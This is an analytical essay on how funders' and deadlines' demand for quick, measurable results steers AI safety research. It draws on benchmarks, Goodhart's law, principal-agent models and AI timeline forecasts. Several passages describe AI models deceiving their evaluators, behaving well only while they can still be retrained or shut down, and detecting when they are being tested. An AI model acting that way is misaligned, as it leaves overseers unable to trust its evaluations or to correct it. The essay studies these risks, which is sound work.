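# Pressure for quick, measurable progress in AI safety research and its effect on research priorities

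## What the pressure is and what it is said to do

AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems. One part of it, alignment research, aims to make systems do what their developers intend. The funders, companies and governments that pay for this work or rely on it mostly want results they can see within months. Critics inside the field complain that this draws researchers to problems where progress is easy to measure and away from the problems that determine whether advanced AI is safe. Others reply that when nobody can check research, its mistakes go unnoticed.

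Suppose a researcher joins MATS, a nonprofit that trains newcomers to the field, in autumn 2026. The fellowship lasts ten weeks, and MATS (2026) offers a stipend of $5,000 a month plus $8,000 a month for computing. She is considering two projects. For one, she would try to raise a model's score on a published test of whether it refuses dangerous requests. She could run the test in her first week, try a new training method in the second, and know by the fourth whether the score had changed. For the other project, she would ask how anyone could distinguish a model that has the aims its developers wanted from one that behaves well only to avoid being retrained. There is no agreed test for that, so she might finish with a much better understanding of why the question is hard but very few results to present.

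Under the terms for MATS's autumn 2026 cohort, published on a page titled *Summer 2022*, fellows write up their planned deliverables by the middle of the programme and should have "a tangible research output" at the end. Fellows could still choose a harder project, since MATS has a theory track and the output has in the past involved a symposium presentation, which could be a good account of a dead end. But a benchmark is the safer choice. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth describes a similar case, in which one newcomer gives up on a hard question after a few months and another carries on with an easier one because he has something to show.

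### Targets and proxies

A safety researcher cares about whether a future model will behave safely when it matters. She can't observe this target, so she uses a measurable proxy, such as the share of dangerous requests that today's model declines. A benchmark standardizes the proxy with a fixed set of test items and a scoring rule, so everyone can compare models or methods on the same set.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) notes that the idea comes from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure things that no instrument can measure directly. The "construct" is the attribute behind the score. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), it is a model's tendency to decline harmful requests. A model that refused any message containing the word "kill" would score well on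 a list of murderous requests, but for a reason that has little to do with recognising harm, since it would also refuse to help a programmer kill a frozen process.

The gap widens when people read more into the number. HELM Safety combines five benchmarks into one normalised average, and *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* notes that people commonly read this average as a measurement of how safe a model is. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has argued that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may not reveal how models behave in real situations, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) calls this kind of measurement a "proxy-of-a-proxy", because researchers first turn an abstract idea of safety into prompts or scenarios, then turn the model's replies into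 a number, and can lose something at both steps. Repeating the test doesn't help, because a benchmark can return the same score every time and still leave out much of what it is supposed to cover. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes this point when it separates reliability from validity.

A test can have poor construct validity from the start, or it can become less valid as people use it. Under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure that people use as a goal tends to stop tracking what they chose it to track. For example, Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at Cisco, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, that could mean the companies are training on it.

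Arguments about research priorities also use the terms "tractable" and "timelines". A problem is tractable if more work on it is likely to produce progress. Making a model resist a known list of tricks is tractable, since a few more engineers will probably lower the failure rate further. A problem can be tractable without being measurable, as when a mathematician makes progress on a proof that has no score, but people easily confuse the two because an improving score is such convincing evidence of progress. Timelines are estimates of when AI of a stated, very high capability will arrive. Two funders who agree on everything else may back different research if one expects such AI in three years and the other expects it in 2045.

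### Why every measure of safety is indirect

Capability is easier to measure than safety. To find out whether a model can transcribe a speech, a developer plays it a speech and reads the transcript. Some safety questions can be tested just as directly, such as whether a model produces toxic language. But the harm that most concerns alignment researchers would come from a very capable system with a real opportunity to do damage. Testers can't responsibly give a dangerous system that opportunity again and again to measure how often it causes harm. Instead, they observe weaker systems, or the same system in a staged setting, and infer how it would behave in the real situation.

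Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote in his Cold Takes blog post *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* that he wished AI safety research were like car safety research. Crash tests give engineers a pretty good idea of what would happen in a real crash, and a steering fault will probably show up on a quiet road. If they miss a problem, the worst case tends to be a handful of accidents and a recall. With AI, he sees four ways a good test result can mislead.

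He calls the first the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times and looked unusually clean until an investigation exposed his doping. Suppose developers notice that a model gives false answers, or that it falsifies a website's loading times when asked to make the site faster. They change the training and then catch fewer such incidents. The model may have become more honest, but it may instead have become better at deceiving them, or have learned to judge when they would catch it and behave well only then. The developers can't tell which happened from the lower count alone, because all three would reduce it.

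The King Lear problem is that an AI might behave well for as long as humans can retrain it or shut it down, and differently once they can't. Lear's daughters similarly flattered him while he was deciding their fate and showed their contempt once he had given up the throne. Karnofsky compares this with Volkswagen, which programmed engines to switch on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times more nitrogen oxide. He guesses that regulators caught the company because they could test cars on real roads and could understand the device used to cheat. Both would be harder with AI. Giving an AI a real chance to disempower humanity in order to test it would be too dangerous, and developers may not understand the system's inner workings well enough to find the equivalent of the device.

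Researchers also face the "lab mice" problem, which is that the systems they most need to study don't exist yet. They are in the position of someone studying human medicine with only mice to experiment on. The "first contact" problem comes later. Even if every method works on AI of roughly human ability, it may fail on AI far beyond that without anyone noticing, because such a system could look honest while it prepares something else.

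Karnofsky's lab mice comparison is partly out of date, because he made it when few systems seemed to deceive their supervisors. By July 2026 Lawrence Chan, formerly of the testing organisation METR, was telling Axios that models had started to cheat more and to learn when someone is evaluating them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes a statement by Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where the models believe nobody is watching. This partly helps research, since researchers can now experiment on such behaviour, but it also turns the Armstrong and Lear problems from predictions into practical difficulties. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that there is "pretty strong evidence" that current systems do not game their tasks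 for the sake of any very long-term goal. Researchers therefore still have to rely on analogy to study the behaviour that worries people most.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, thought Karnofsky's categories left something out. MIRI's *Truth and Advantage*, a reply to a draft of his essay, uses the example of an AI whose makers would rather it didn't learn that the Earth is round. As the AI gets smarter and picks up tools like trigonometry and telescopes, it eventually works this out, without lying or waiting for anyone to look away. In the same way, a model that passed every test in good faith might later discover that misleading its supervisors is sometimes to its advantage. If MIRI is right, a safety test can be valid when it is run and still go out of date as the model improves.

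### Where the pressure comes from

Research grants tend to be paid in instalments that require progress reports. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, opened a £15 million fund for alignment research in July 2025. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, applicants had to set out deliverables with a timeline, and assessors looked for "clear, tangible outputs" and considered the fit with industry or regulatory needs. Grantees are paid monthly in arrears, against milestone reports. AISI received more than 800 applications and announced 60 grantees, so applicants have a strong incentive to write to the criteria. The criteria do not all favour quick, measurable work, however. AISI also asked for originality that goes beyond incremental improvements to existing work, and a "tangible output" can be a theorem.

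Short training programmes compress the same cycle. For its summer 2026 fellowship, MATS (2026) based funded extensions on a mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of what the fellow had produced in twelve weeks. Anthropic funds its fellows for four months with the goal of producing a public output, such as a paper submission. Over 80% of its earlier fellows produced papers. Conference deadlines add to the pressure because the large machine-learning conferences, such as NeurIPS and ICML, each take submissions once a year, so a result that comes a week late has to wait for the next venue.

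Release dates mainly put pressure on the people who test models before launch. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates what models can do in biology, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model and got four, although a standard adopted by several evaluation organisations says an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. Earlier, in April 2025, The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* relayed a Financial Times report that testers had six months with GPT-4 and only days with the later o3. OpenAI pointed to efficiency gains from automated testing, and its head of safety systems said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. He may be right, but automation helps less with tests that nobody has yet turned into a procedure.

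Regulators need something they can write into a rule, and a developer who must evaluate a model by a fixed date will use the tests that exist by then. Forecasts of when very powerful AI will arrive put more direct pressure on researchers. Anyone who expects it within a few years will struggle to justify a research programme that needs fifteen years, and Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues that detailed plans using "current shovel-ready techniques" look most valuable if timelines are short. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, however, argues that even an unfinished agenda could be useful, because AI systems that can do research could later take it over.

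### Four claims, and the reply

People usually present the criticism of pressure for quick, measurable progress as a single claim, but it depends on four separate things being true. They often treat evidence for one of these as evidence for the others.

1. The pressure exists. Funders, employers and deadlines reward safety researchers for results that they can show soon. Selection criteria, contract terms and testing windows are evidence here, and the examples above go a good part of the way.
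2. The pressure moves effort toward what researchers can measure. This takes more than a count of benchmark papers. People trained in machine learning may simply like benchmarks, and would write the same papers with ten years of unconditional funding.
3. What researchers can measure departs from what matters. If scores on today's tests predicted how future systems behave, then moving effort toward them would do little harm. Critics think the field suffers from a streetlight effect, a habit of searching where it is easy to look, and Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* adds a related worry about problems that company leaders and policymakers can't readily see.
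4. The loss exceeds what measurable feedback gains. A flawed measure can still be worth having. To establish this claim, a critic has to compare the research that pressure produces with the research that people would do without it, and nobody gets to observe the second.

Those who defend quick, checkable results agree with Karnofsky that safety is hard to measure, but they draw the opposite conclusion. Without a test, a researcher can judge her progress only by her own sense of it and perhaps the approval of colleagues who share her assumptions. She could spend three years on a wrong theory of how advanced AI systems form goals without discovering the error, when an experiment might have revealed it in an afternoon, at least for today's models. Some researchers therefore favour proxy tasks, which are tasks on existing models with outcomes anyone can check. CeSIA, the French Centre for AI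 Safety, warns that the field's lack of clear feedback loops can lead to an "illusion of understanding" and then to an illusion of control.

CeSIA warns that measurable progress can mislead researchers too. It suspects that the visible improvement from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method that trains models on people's ratings of their answers, may create an illusion of alignment and make a deceptive model harder to spot. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an older post, makes both complaints. It says many alignment researchers were doing blue-sky theory with little connection to real models, while others were working on techniques that might work now but would predictably fail on superhuman systems.

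The defenders can point to results. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, told NPR that evaluation results are among the industry's best evidence about the safety of its models, even though it's hard to say at any given time whether the evaluations are sufficient. Until there were models to test, people could only argue about points like Mallen's on long-term goals. A defender can grant that the pressure is real, that it influences what people work on, and that today's scores miss a good deal of what matters, and still ask what the researcher at MATS would do with her ten weeks if she turned the benchmark down. The researcher might start on the right question, but she might also pick a wrong one, and without a test it could take her years to find out.

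## Why rewards for measurable output shift effort

Around 1990, Americans were arguing about whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the test left out. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) built an economic model of this kind of dispute in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* and showed that the opponents could be right even if the test was accurate and the teachers were honest. A MATS fellow choosing between a benchmark and an open question faces much the same incentives as those teachers.

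### One worker and two tasks

In the simplest version of the model, a worker divides her effort between two tasks, putting t₁ into one her employer can measure and t₂ into one the employer can't. The employer sees t₁ plus some random error, and pays a fixed wage plus α₁ for each unit of measured performance. The employer has to decide how large α₁ should be.

A worker adds measured effort until the burden of a little more, such as fatigue, equals the extra pay, α₁. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people like working up to a point, so she also does some unmeasured work for no extra pay, but stops when more of it would become a burden. If both tasks draw on the same energy, a higher α₁ leads her to do more measured work, which makes the next hour of unmeasured work more tiring, so she does less of it.

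The employer's best α₁ gives the greatest total benefit after subtracting the cost of the worker's effort and the cost of the risk she bears when luck affects her pay. As long as she does some of each task, it is:

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + r · σ₁² · (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

- B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task.
- C₁₁ is how fast the cost of an extra unit of measured effort rises as the worker does more of it, and C₂₂ is the same for unmeasured effort.
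- C₁₂ is how much more an extra unit of one kind of effort costs her when she does more of the other. It is positive if the tasks compete and negative if one makes the other easier.
- r is how strongly she dislikes risk.
- σ₁² is the variance of the error in the measurement.

The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much unmeasured effort she drops for each unit of measured effort she adds. The numerator is therefore the value of the added unit minus the value of the unmeasured effort she drops. The denominator reduces the reward further if the measure is noisy and she dislikes risk.

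Suppose B₁ is 2, B₂ is 3, C₁₁ and C₂₂ are both 1, and r · σ₁² is 0.5. If the tasks don't compete, the best reward is about 1.33. If C₁₂ is 0.5, so that each unit of measured effort displaces half a unit of the other kind, the best reward falls to about 0.36. Even eliminating measurement error would raise it only to 0.5. If each unit displaces two thirds of a unit, the best reward is zero. Beyond that, the formula gives a negative number, meaning the employer would like to pay the worker to do less measured work. But if she can freely lower her measured performance, she could collect that payment without doing anything useful, so the best reward the employer can offer is still zero.

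The reward also falls to zero when the tasks are perfect substitutes, meaning that the worker cares only about her total effort, not how she divides it. Any positive α₁ would then draw all her effort to the measured task. With a fixed wage, she doesn't mind how she divides her effort, so she can follow the employer's wishes. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why homeowners rarely include a bonus for finishing on time in a remodelling contract. The bonus would be easy to write, but the homeowner also wants care and good advice, and the builder would neglect both to finish sooner.

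But some kinds of research make each other easier. A researcher who spends a month running a refusal benchmark may notice odd behaviour that gives her an idea about how models form goals. C₁₂ is then negative and the best reward on the benchmark rises, to about 2.5 if C₁₂ is −0.5 in the example above. C₁₂ is negative only if one kind of work reduces the effort that the other takes. It isn't enough for a benchmark result and a theory to be worth more together than apart, because the formula has no term for that.

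### Ten months of research

An example with invented numbers illustrates how large the loss might be. A safety researcher has 10 months to divide between m months of measured work and u months of unmeasured work. The safety value of her work is 2√m + 3√u. The square roots mean that the first month on either kind of work achieves more than the eighth. Her visible output, which a funder can count, is √m.

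If she cares only about safety value, she spends about 3.1 months on measured work and 6.9 on the rest. Now suppose visible output also earns her a bonus worth 4√m to her. She still cares about safety as much as before, but she now maximises 6√m + 3√u. The table also shows a smaller bonus, worth √m.

| What she maximises | Measured work | Unmeasured work | Visible output (√m) | Safety value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
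| 2√m + 3√u (no bonus) | 3.1 months | 6.9 months | 1.75 | 11.4 |
| 3√m + 3√u (small bonus) | 5 months | 5 months | 2.24 | 11.2 |
| 6√m + 3√u (large bonus) | 8 months | 2 months | 2.83 | 9.9 |

With the large bonus, visible output rises by about 61% while safety value falls by about 13%. A funder who looked only at visible output would think the bonus had worked very well. The small bonus shifts almost two months of the researcher's time but lowers safety value by only 2%, because near the best split a month is worth nearly as much on one kind of work as on the other. Evidence that funders influence what researchers do is therefore not enough to show that they do much harm.

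The example leaves out the main argument for measurement, which is that quick feedback makes research better. If feedback made all her work 20% more productive, the distorted split of 8 and 2 months would have a value of 11.9, more than the 11.4 she could achieve with the ideal split and no feedback. The two values are equal when feedback raises her productivity by a little over 15%.

A benchmark may give feedback only on the work it measures. If so, the measured work would have to become about 37% more productive for her to break even. The figure is higher partly because the bonus would now draw even more of her time, about 8.8 months, into measured work.

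The feedback is also separate from the bonus. If she could use the score to check her ideas without anyone paying her for it, she would keep both the ideal split and the 20% gain, for a value of 13.7. This may be hard to arrange, since a funder who can see a score will be tempted to use it to decide whom to fund.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

In the multitask model, the employer accurately measures some of the worker's tasks, and the harm comes from the unmeasured work she stops doing. Goodhart's law covers cases in which the measure stops tracking the goal. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. The safety examples below are hypothetical.

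The *regressional* form comes from selecting on a noisy measure. Suppose a lab tries 50 training methods, scores each on a refusal benchmark and adopts the winner. Each score is the method's real effect plus some luck, so the winner probably had good luck as well as a good method. If luck and real effects both follow a bell curve and vary equally, a method that scores 10 points above average has an expected real effect only 5 points above average. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid this. The lab should still adopt the winner, but it can lower its estimate of the real effect to account for luck. Because this correction is possible, *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the regressional form the easiest to beat.

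That advice depends on how large the errors can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome of optimising a measure very hard depends on how often the gap between the measure and the goal is extremely large. The paper distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimisation is useless, from a strong one, under which it does harm. If a few of the 50 methods get enormous scores for reasons unrelated to safety, the winner will probably be one of them.

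In the *extremal* form, selection pushes a system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for. Human reviewers could fail in a similar way. A lab might judge its coding models by how many security flaws reviewers find in their code. While the code is simple, a lower count means that the code has fewer flaws. Once a model writes code that the reviewers can barely follow, they find fewer flaws because they miss more of them. A lab that picks the model with the lowest count may then pick the one whose code is hardest to check.

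*Embedded Agency* argues that this form is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply with little warning. The post *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* is more optimistic and treats both regressional and extremal failures as mistakes that people should be able to avoid, since they already know what to worry about. That seems right for the reviewers, who can tell when they no longer understand the code. It is less convincing for systems that don't exist yet, and *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) points out that earlier studies of Goodhart's law in AI did not examine which models would be informative about the most extreme cases.

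The *causal* form arises when someone acts on the measure and the action doesn't affect the goal. Suppose the head of a lab notices that teams which run more evaluations before a release have fewer incidents afterwards. This is because experienced staff both run more evaluations and make fewer mistakes. She buys software that triples the number of evaluations each team runs. The count goes up, but the staff are no more experienced, so the number of incidents may hardly change. This can happen without anyone cheating. Manheim and Garrabrant add that even if she fully understood the causes, she could fail to foresee how her action would change the relationship between evaluations and incidents.

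The *adversarial* form requires a second person with different goals. A grant-maker might pay for each new dangerous behaviour that a researcher documents in a model. The researcher could then write prompts that all but instruct the model to misbehave and report ten variations as ten discoveries. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of response a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British bounty on dead ones. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a real case from 1989, in which a geography teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her students answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

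*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category and that the regressional form doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection matters for the argument over research priorities because the lab with 50 training methods would be disappointed by its winner even if no researcher had changed what she worked on. Disappointing results from high-scoring methods are therefore weak evidence that pressure has moved effort to the wrong problems.

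### Paying people to explore

A funder might respond by rewarding bold research instead. In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) works out how to do this when an employer can see a worker's results but not what she tried. The worker in his model either succeeds or fails in each of two periods. She can use a familiar method with a known chance of success, try a new method whose chance is unknown, or shirk. The new method is less likely to work at first, but a success would be good evidence that it is better than the familiar one.

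For example, suppose a familiar method works 50% of the time. A new method has a 40% chance of being one that works 90% of the time, and a 60% chance of being one that works only 10% of the time. Someone who uses the familiar method twice can expect 1.00 successes. Someone who tries the new method, keeps it if it works and otherwise goes back to the familiar one can expect 1.04. Exploring is therefore slightly better over two attempts, but the first attempt succeeds only 42% of the time, against 50% for the familiar method. A funder who pays for success on the first attempt gives people a reason not to explore.

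In Manso's best contract for exploration, the employer therefore pays nothing for an early success. The worker earns a reward if she succeeds twice, or if she fails and then succeeds. If she succeeds and then fails, she gets nothing, even though she has also succeeded once. By waiting, the employer learns more about what the worker did in the first period.

Tolerating early failure mostly means that a worker who fails keeps her job and her chance of a later reward. Manso finds that the employer should pay for the failure itself only when exploration is "radical" and the familiar method takes little enough effort to tempt the worker. Exploration is radical when an early failure is a stronger sign that she tried something new than two successes would be. It isn't radical in the example above, where a failure is 1.16 times as likely with the new method as with the familiar one, and two successes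 are 1.32 times as likely. Since the easiest way to fail is to do nothing, a contract that pays for failure must also reward later success.

Short contracts can't reproduce this arrangement. If the new method takes enough extra effort, no series of short contracts will get the worker to try it. A twelve-week fellowship whose extension depends on the fellow's output closely resembles the model's short contracts, and losing the extension is a bit like being dismissed. Manso finds that the threat of dismissal discourages shirking but also pushes people toward the familiar method. If shirking is the bigger danger, the threat can be worth having even when the employer wants exploration. A funder who knows little about a newcomer may be in that position.

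Manso's results also give some support to people who want measurable feedback. In a version of the model where only the employer sees the first result, the employer has to tell the worker what it was, or she won't know whether to continue with the new method. But paying her for a good early result would discourage her from exploring.

It can be hard to convince people that they are allowed to fail. Manso describes a team at Bank of America whose job was to test new services in 25 branches. The bank set a target failure rate of 30%, but only 10% of the experiments failed in the first year. The team's leader explained that they were trying to sell themselves to the rest of the bank and feared losing its acceptance if too many experiments failed.

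The bigger difficulty in alignment research is that a funder who waits five years to judge a theory of how models form goals may still be unable to observe whether it is true of the systems that matter. The employer in Manso's model, by contrast, eventually sees whether the work succeeded. A longer contract helps when results come late, but the funder still needs a result to evaluate.

### Researchers' motives and the judgement of peers

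Most people who go into AI safety research presumably care about safety, which can greatly reduce the loss from rewarding measurable output but doesn't remove it. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker who wants exactly what her employer wants produces the best outcome with no performance pay. The researcher with 10 months already cared about safety value, but the bonus still changed her plans and caused a 13% loss. If she cared twice as much about safety value and the bonus stayed the same, she would spend 6.4 months on measured work and the loss would shrink to about 6%. If she cared only about visible output, she would spend all 10 months on measured work and the loss would be about 45%.

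Some evidence suggests that scientists resist their incentives. In biomedicine and chemistry, *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013) found that researchers avoid most opportunities for risky, high-impact work, yet take more risk than they would if they only wanted to maximise citations. Prize winners use rare and risky strategies more often than other scientists. Prizes are also rewards, so some of this risk-taking may be a bet on recognition rather than a sign of devotion to the subject.

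Effort can also shift toward measurable output when researchers have good motives, if funders keep choosing the people with the most visible results. In the simulations in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019), competition for credit can leave a community with only cautious labs. Wentworth makes a similar selection argument about alignment research.

A funder could instead give the two kinds of work to different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer with two identical workers should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong rewards, and the other the tasks that are hardest to measure, with weaker rewards. An organisation might pay contractors by results to run standard evaluations and pay its theorists fixed salaries. Holmstrom and Milgrom admit that they exaggerate how freely employers can divide tasks, and many tasks in safety research are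 hard to divide. For example, someone who builds a benchmark also has to judge whether it measures the right thing. The funder would also still have to decide how many theorists to hire, and could favour measurable work at that stage.

The assumption that nobody can assess the unmeasured work is also too strong. A colleague can read a theoretical argument and find a gap in it, or notice that someone has spent a year on a serious attempt that failed. Manso notes that if an employer has even a noisy signal of what a worker did, the best contract uses it alongside the worker's results. Expert judgement can provide such a signal, which is one reason to let reviewers assess originality as well as deliverables.

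But reviewers have biases too. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), which applies the multitask argument to AI research and peer review, cites an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues that randomly assigned evaluators to research proposals. The evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals, and their scores also depended on how close their expertise was to the topic. Peer review would therefore probably help a theorist who extends a familiar line of argument more than one who starts a new one.

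## Whether short timelines favour quick research

Some people prefer quick results because they expect powerful AI soon, whatever funders reward. Suppose a researcher wants to spend six years working out how models form goals. A colleague who expects AI to outperform human researchers within two years will tell her that she won't finish in time. His argument has four steps:

1. AI powerful enough to transform the world may arrive within a few years.
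2. Research that people finish after that can't help.
3. Present work has the most influence in the scenarios where AI arrives early.
4. Researchers should therefore favour projects that produce results quickly.

In an example with invented numbers, a quick project takes one year and is worth 1 only if powerful AI arrives after year 1, which has a probability of 0.95. A slow project takes six years and is worth 5 only if powerful AI arrives after year 6, which has a probability of 0.10. The quick project has an expected value of 0.95 and the slow one 0.50, so the quick project is better. If the probability of arrival after year 6 were 0.8, the slow project would be better, with an expected value of 4. The two are equal when that probability is 0.19.

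The example somewhat understates the value of quick work, because someone who finishes in a year can start another project. If she did six quick projects worth 1 each, their expected value would be at least 4.95, even when the slow project is worth 4. Slow work is therefore worth more only if quick work has diminishing returns. If each further quick project were worth half as much as the one before, the six together would be worth less than 2.

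### How soon powerful AI may arrive

Some of the shortest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is a system so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

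The group's timelines became much shorter in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

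Lifland and colleagues changed their minds mainly because of a study by METR, which sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of such a large effect by November 2026 had been below 4%.

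Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a commentary from the same month, accepts that forecasts should shorten but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even people who fear extreme risks from AI mostly expect them in a few years, not a few months.

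Other forecasts are decades later. The philosopher Toby Ord gave his own forecast in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* in March 2026, and cited Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research organisation Epoch AI, as an example of someone with long timelines. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, covers a survey of 1,580 AI researchers. The research group AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026.

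| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers alone are preferable to the best human researchers without AI | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Ord | AI could take over the world if misaligned, and doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |
| AI Impacts | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2042 |
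| Erdil | AI fully automates remote work | Median 2045 |
| AI Impacts | Machines could automate every occupation | 50% chance by 2098 |

These dates differ more than the opinions behind them, because they are for different events. An AI company could replace its researchers long before anyone can automate plumbing, so someone could consistently believe both the earliest date and the latest. The two AI Impacts questions sound almost alike, but the answers are 56 years apart, and the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July, lists "forecasting very different things while using the same words" among the common mistakes.

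For a safety researcher, the important date is when her results would stop being useful. That might be when AI can do her job better than she can, or when people can no longer change what AI does. The AI Futures Project's 2027 forecast is about the first of these dates, while Ord's 2038 median is closer to the second, since it concerns AI that could take over if it were misaligned.

But people also disagree about the pace of progress itself. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. This is a reason to expect powerful AI earlier than superforecasters and experts predict, but it is hard to know how much earlier, because errors over 18 months may be a poor guide to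 errors over twenty years.

To rule out the slow project in the example, the colleague needs a chance of more than 81% that powerful AI will arrive within six years, which is a much stronger claim than that it may arrive within a few years. Someone who accepts the November forecast might be that confident, but Ord put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so a book that needs five years to have an effect would keep 80% of its expected value. He guessed that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it would still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI's arrival. He wrote this before METR's study came out, but he was also arguing against relying on any single estimate. Kokotajlo's own forecast at the time had a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with a 10% chance that it would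 arrive after 2050.

The AI Futures Project also forecasts what will happen if progress is as fast as technically feasible, but someone planning research has to allow for a deliberate slowdown, which Lifland and colleagues themselves want. Suppose the example includes a 20% chance of a slowdown that would delay AI past year 6. The slow project's chance of finishing in time then rises from 0.10 to 0.28, and its expected value to 1.40, against 0.96 for the quick project. Even a 10% chance of such a slowdown would make their expected values roughly equal.

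### Whether unfinished research is wasted

Vladimir Nesov's *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, from April 2025, argues that people do not have to finish research before powerful AI arrives, since AI systems could continue an incomplete agenda. Without such an agenda, people would have to rely more on the AI's judgement about what to study. He thought this mattered especially for decision theory and agent foundations, the study of what it means for a system to have goals and act on them, because human researchers might need decades to make such work practical.

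Nesov's argument doesn't require any chance that powerful AI will arrive late. In the example, suppose that AI researchers take over the slow project if it is unfinished when powerful AI arrives, and that it then keeps a tenth of its value, or 0.5. There is a 0.90 chance of this, which adds 0.45 to the project's original expected value of 0.50, so the two projects now tie at 0.95. This estimate is slightly generous to the slow project, because a tenth is a lot to expect if powerful AI arrives in the project's first few months.

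Charbel-Raphaël, one of Nesov's critics, also suggested a figure close to a tenth. In a reply to the post, he agreed that a half-finished paper on decision theory is probably better than nothing, but thought that short timelines reduce the usefulness of long-term research "by probably a factor of 10". He gave no calculation. If he meant that the whole expected value falls to a tenth, the slow project would be worth only 0.50, less than the quick one. His main objection was that theory takes time away from work on existing systems or on governance. He also pointed out that current theory could be wrong, in which case giving it to AI researchers might entrench bad ideas.

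Charbel-Raphaël also suspected motivated reasoning, since people who have invested in long-term theory have an obvious reason to like Nesov's argument. But people who enjoy quick experiments have just as much reason to like the argument for short timelines.

In the discussion of Nesov's post, Nikola Jurkovic pointed out that an agenda is also useless if nobody tells the AI researchers to follow it. He expected company leaders, or AI agents they trust, to decide what the AI workforce studies, so theorists would need to build credibility with them in advance. John Wentworth disagreed because he thought at least one leading company would keep selling access to its models, so outside researchers could prompt them directly. Thane Ruthenis replied that companies might stop selling access to models that were too dangerous or too commercially valuable. If progress accelerated, even a 90-day delay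 in access could leave outsiders with far weaker models.

Events since then give some support to Ruthenis. According to The Indian Express, the models behind the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic were internal and unreleased. Anthropic may release them later, but for now a theorist outside the company can't have them work on her unfinished agenda.

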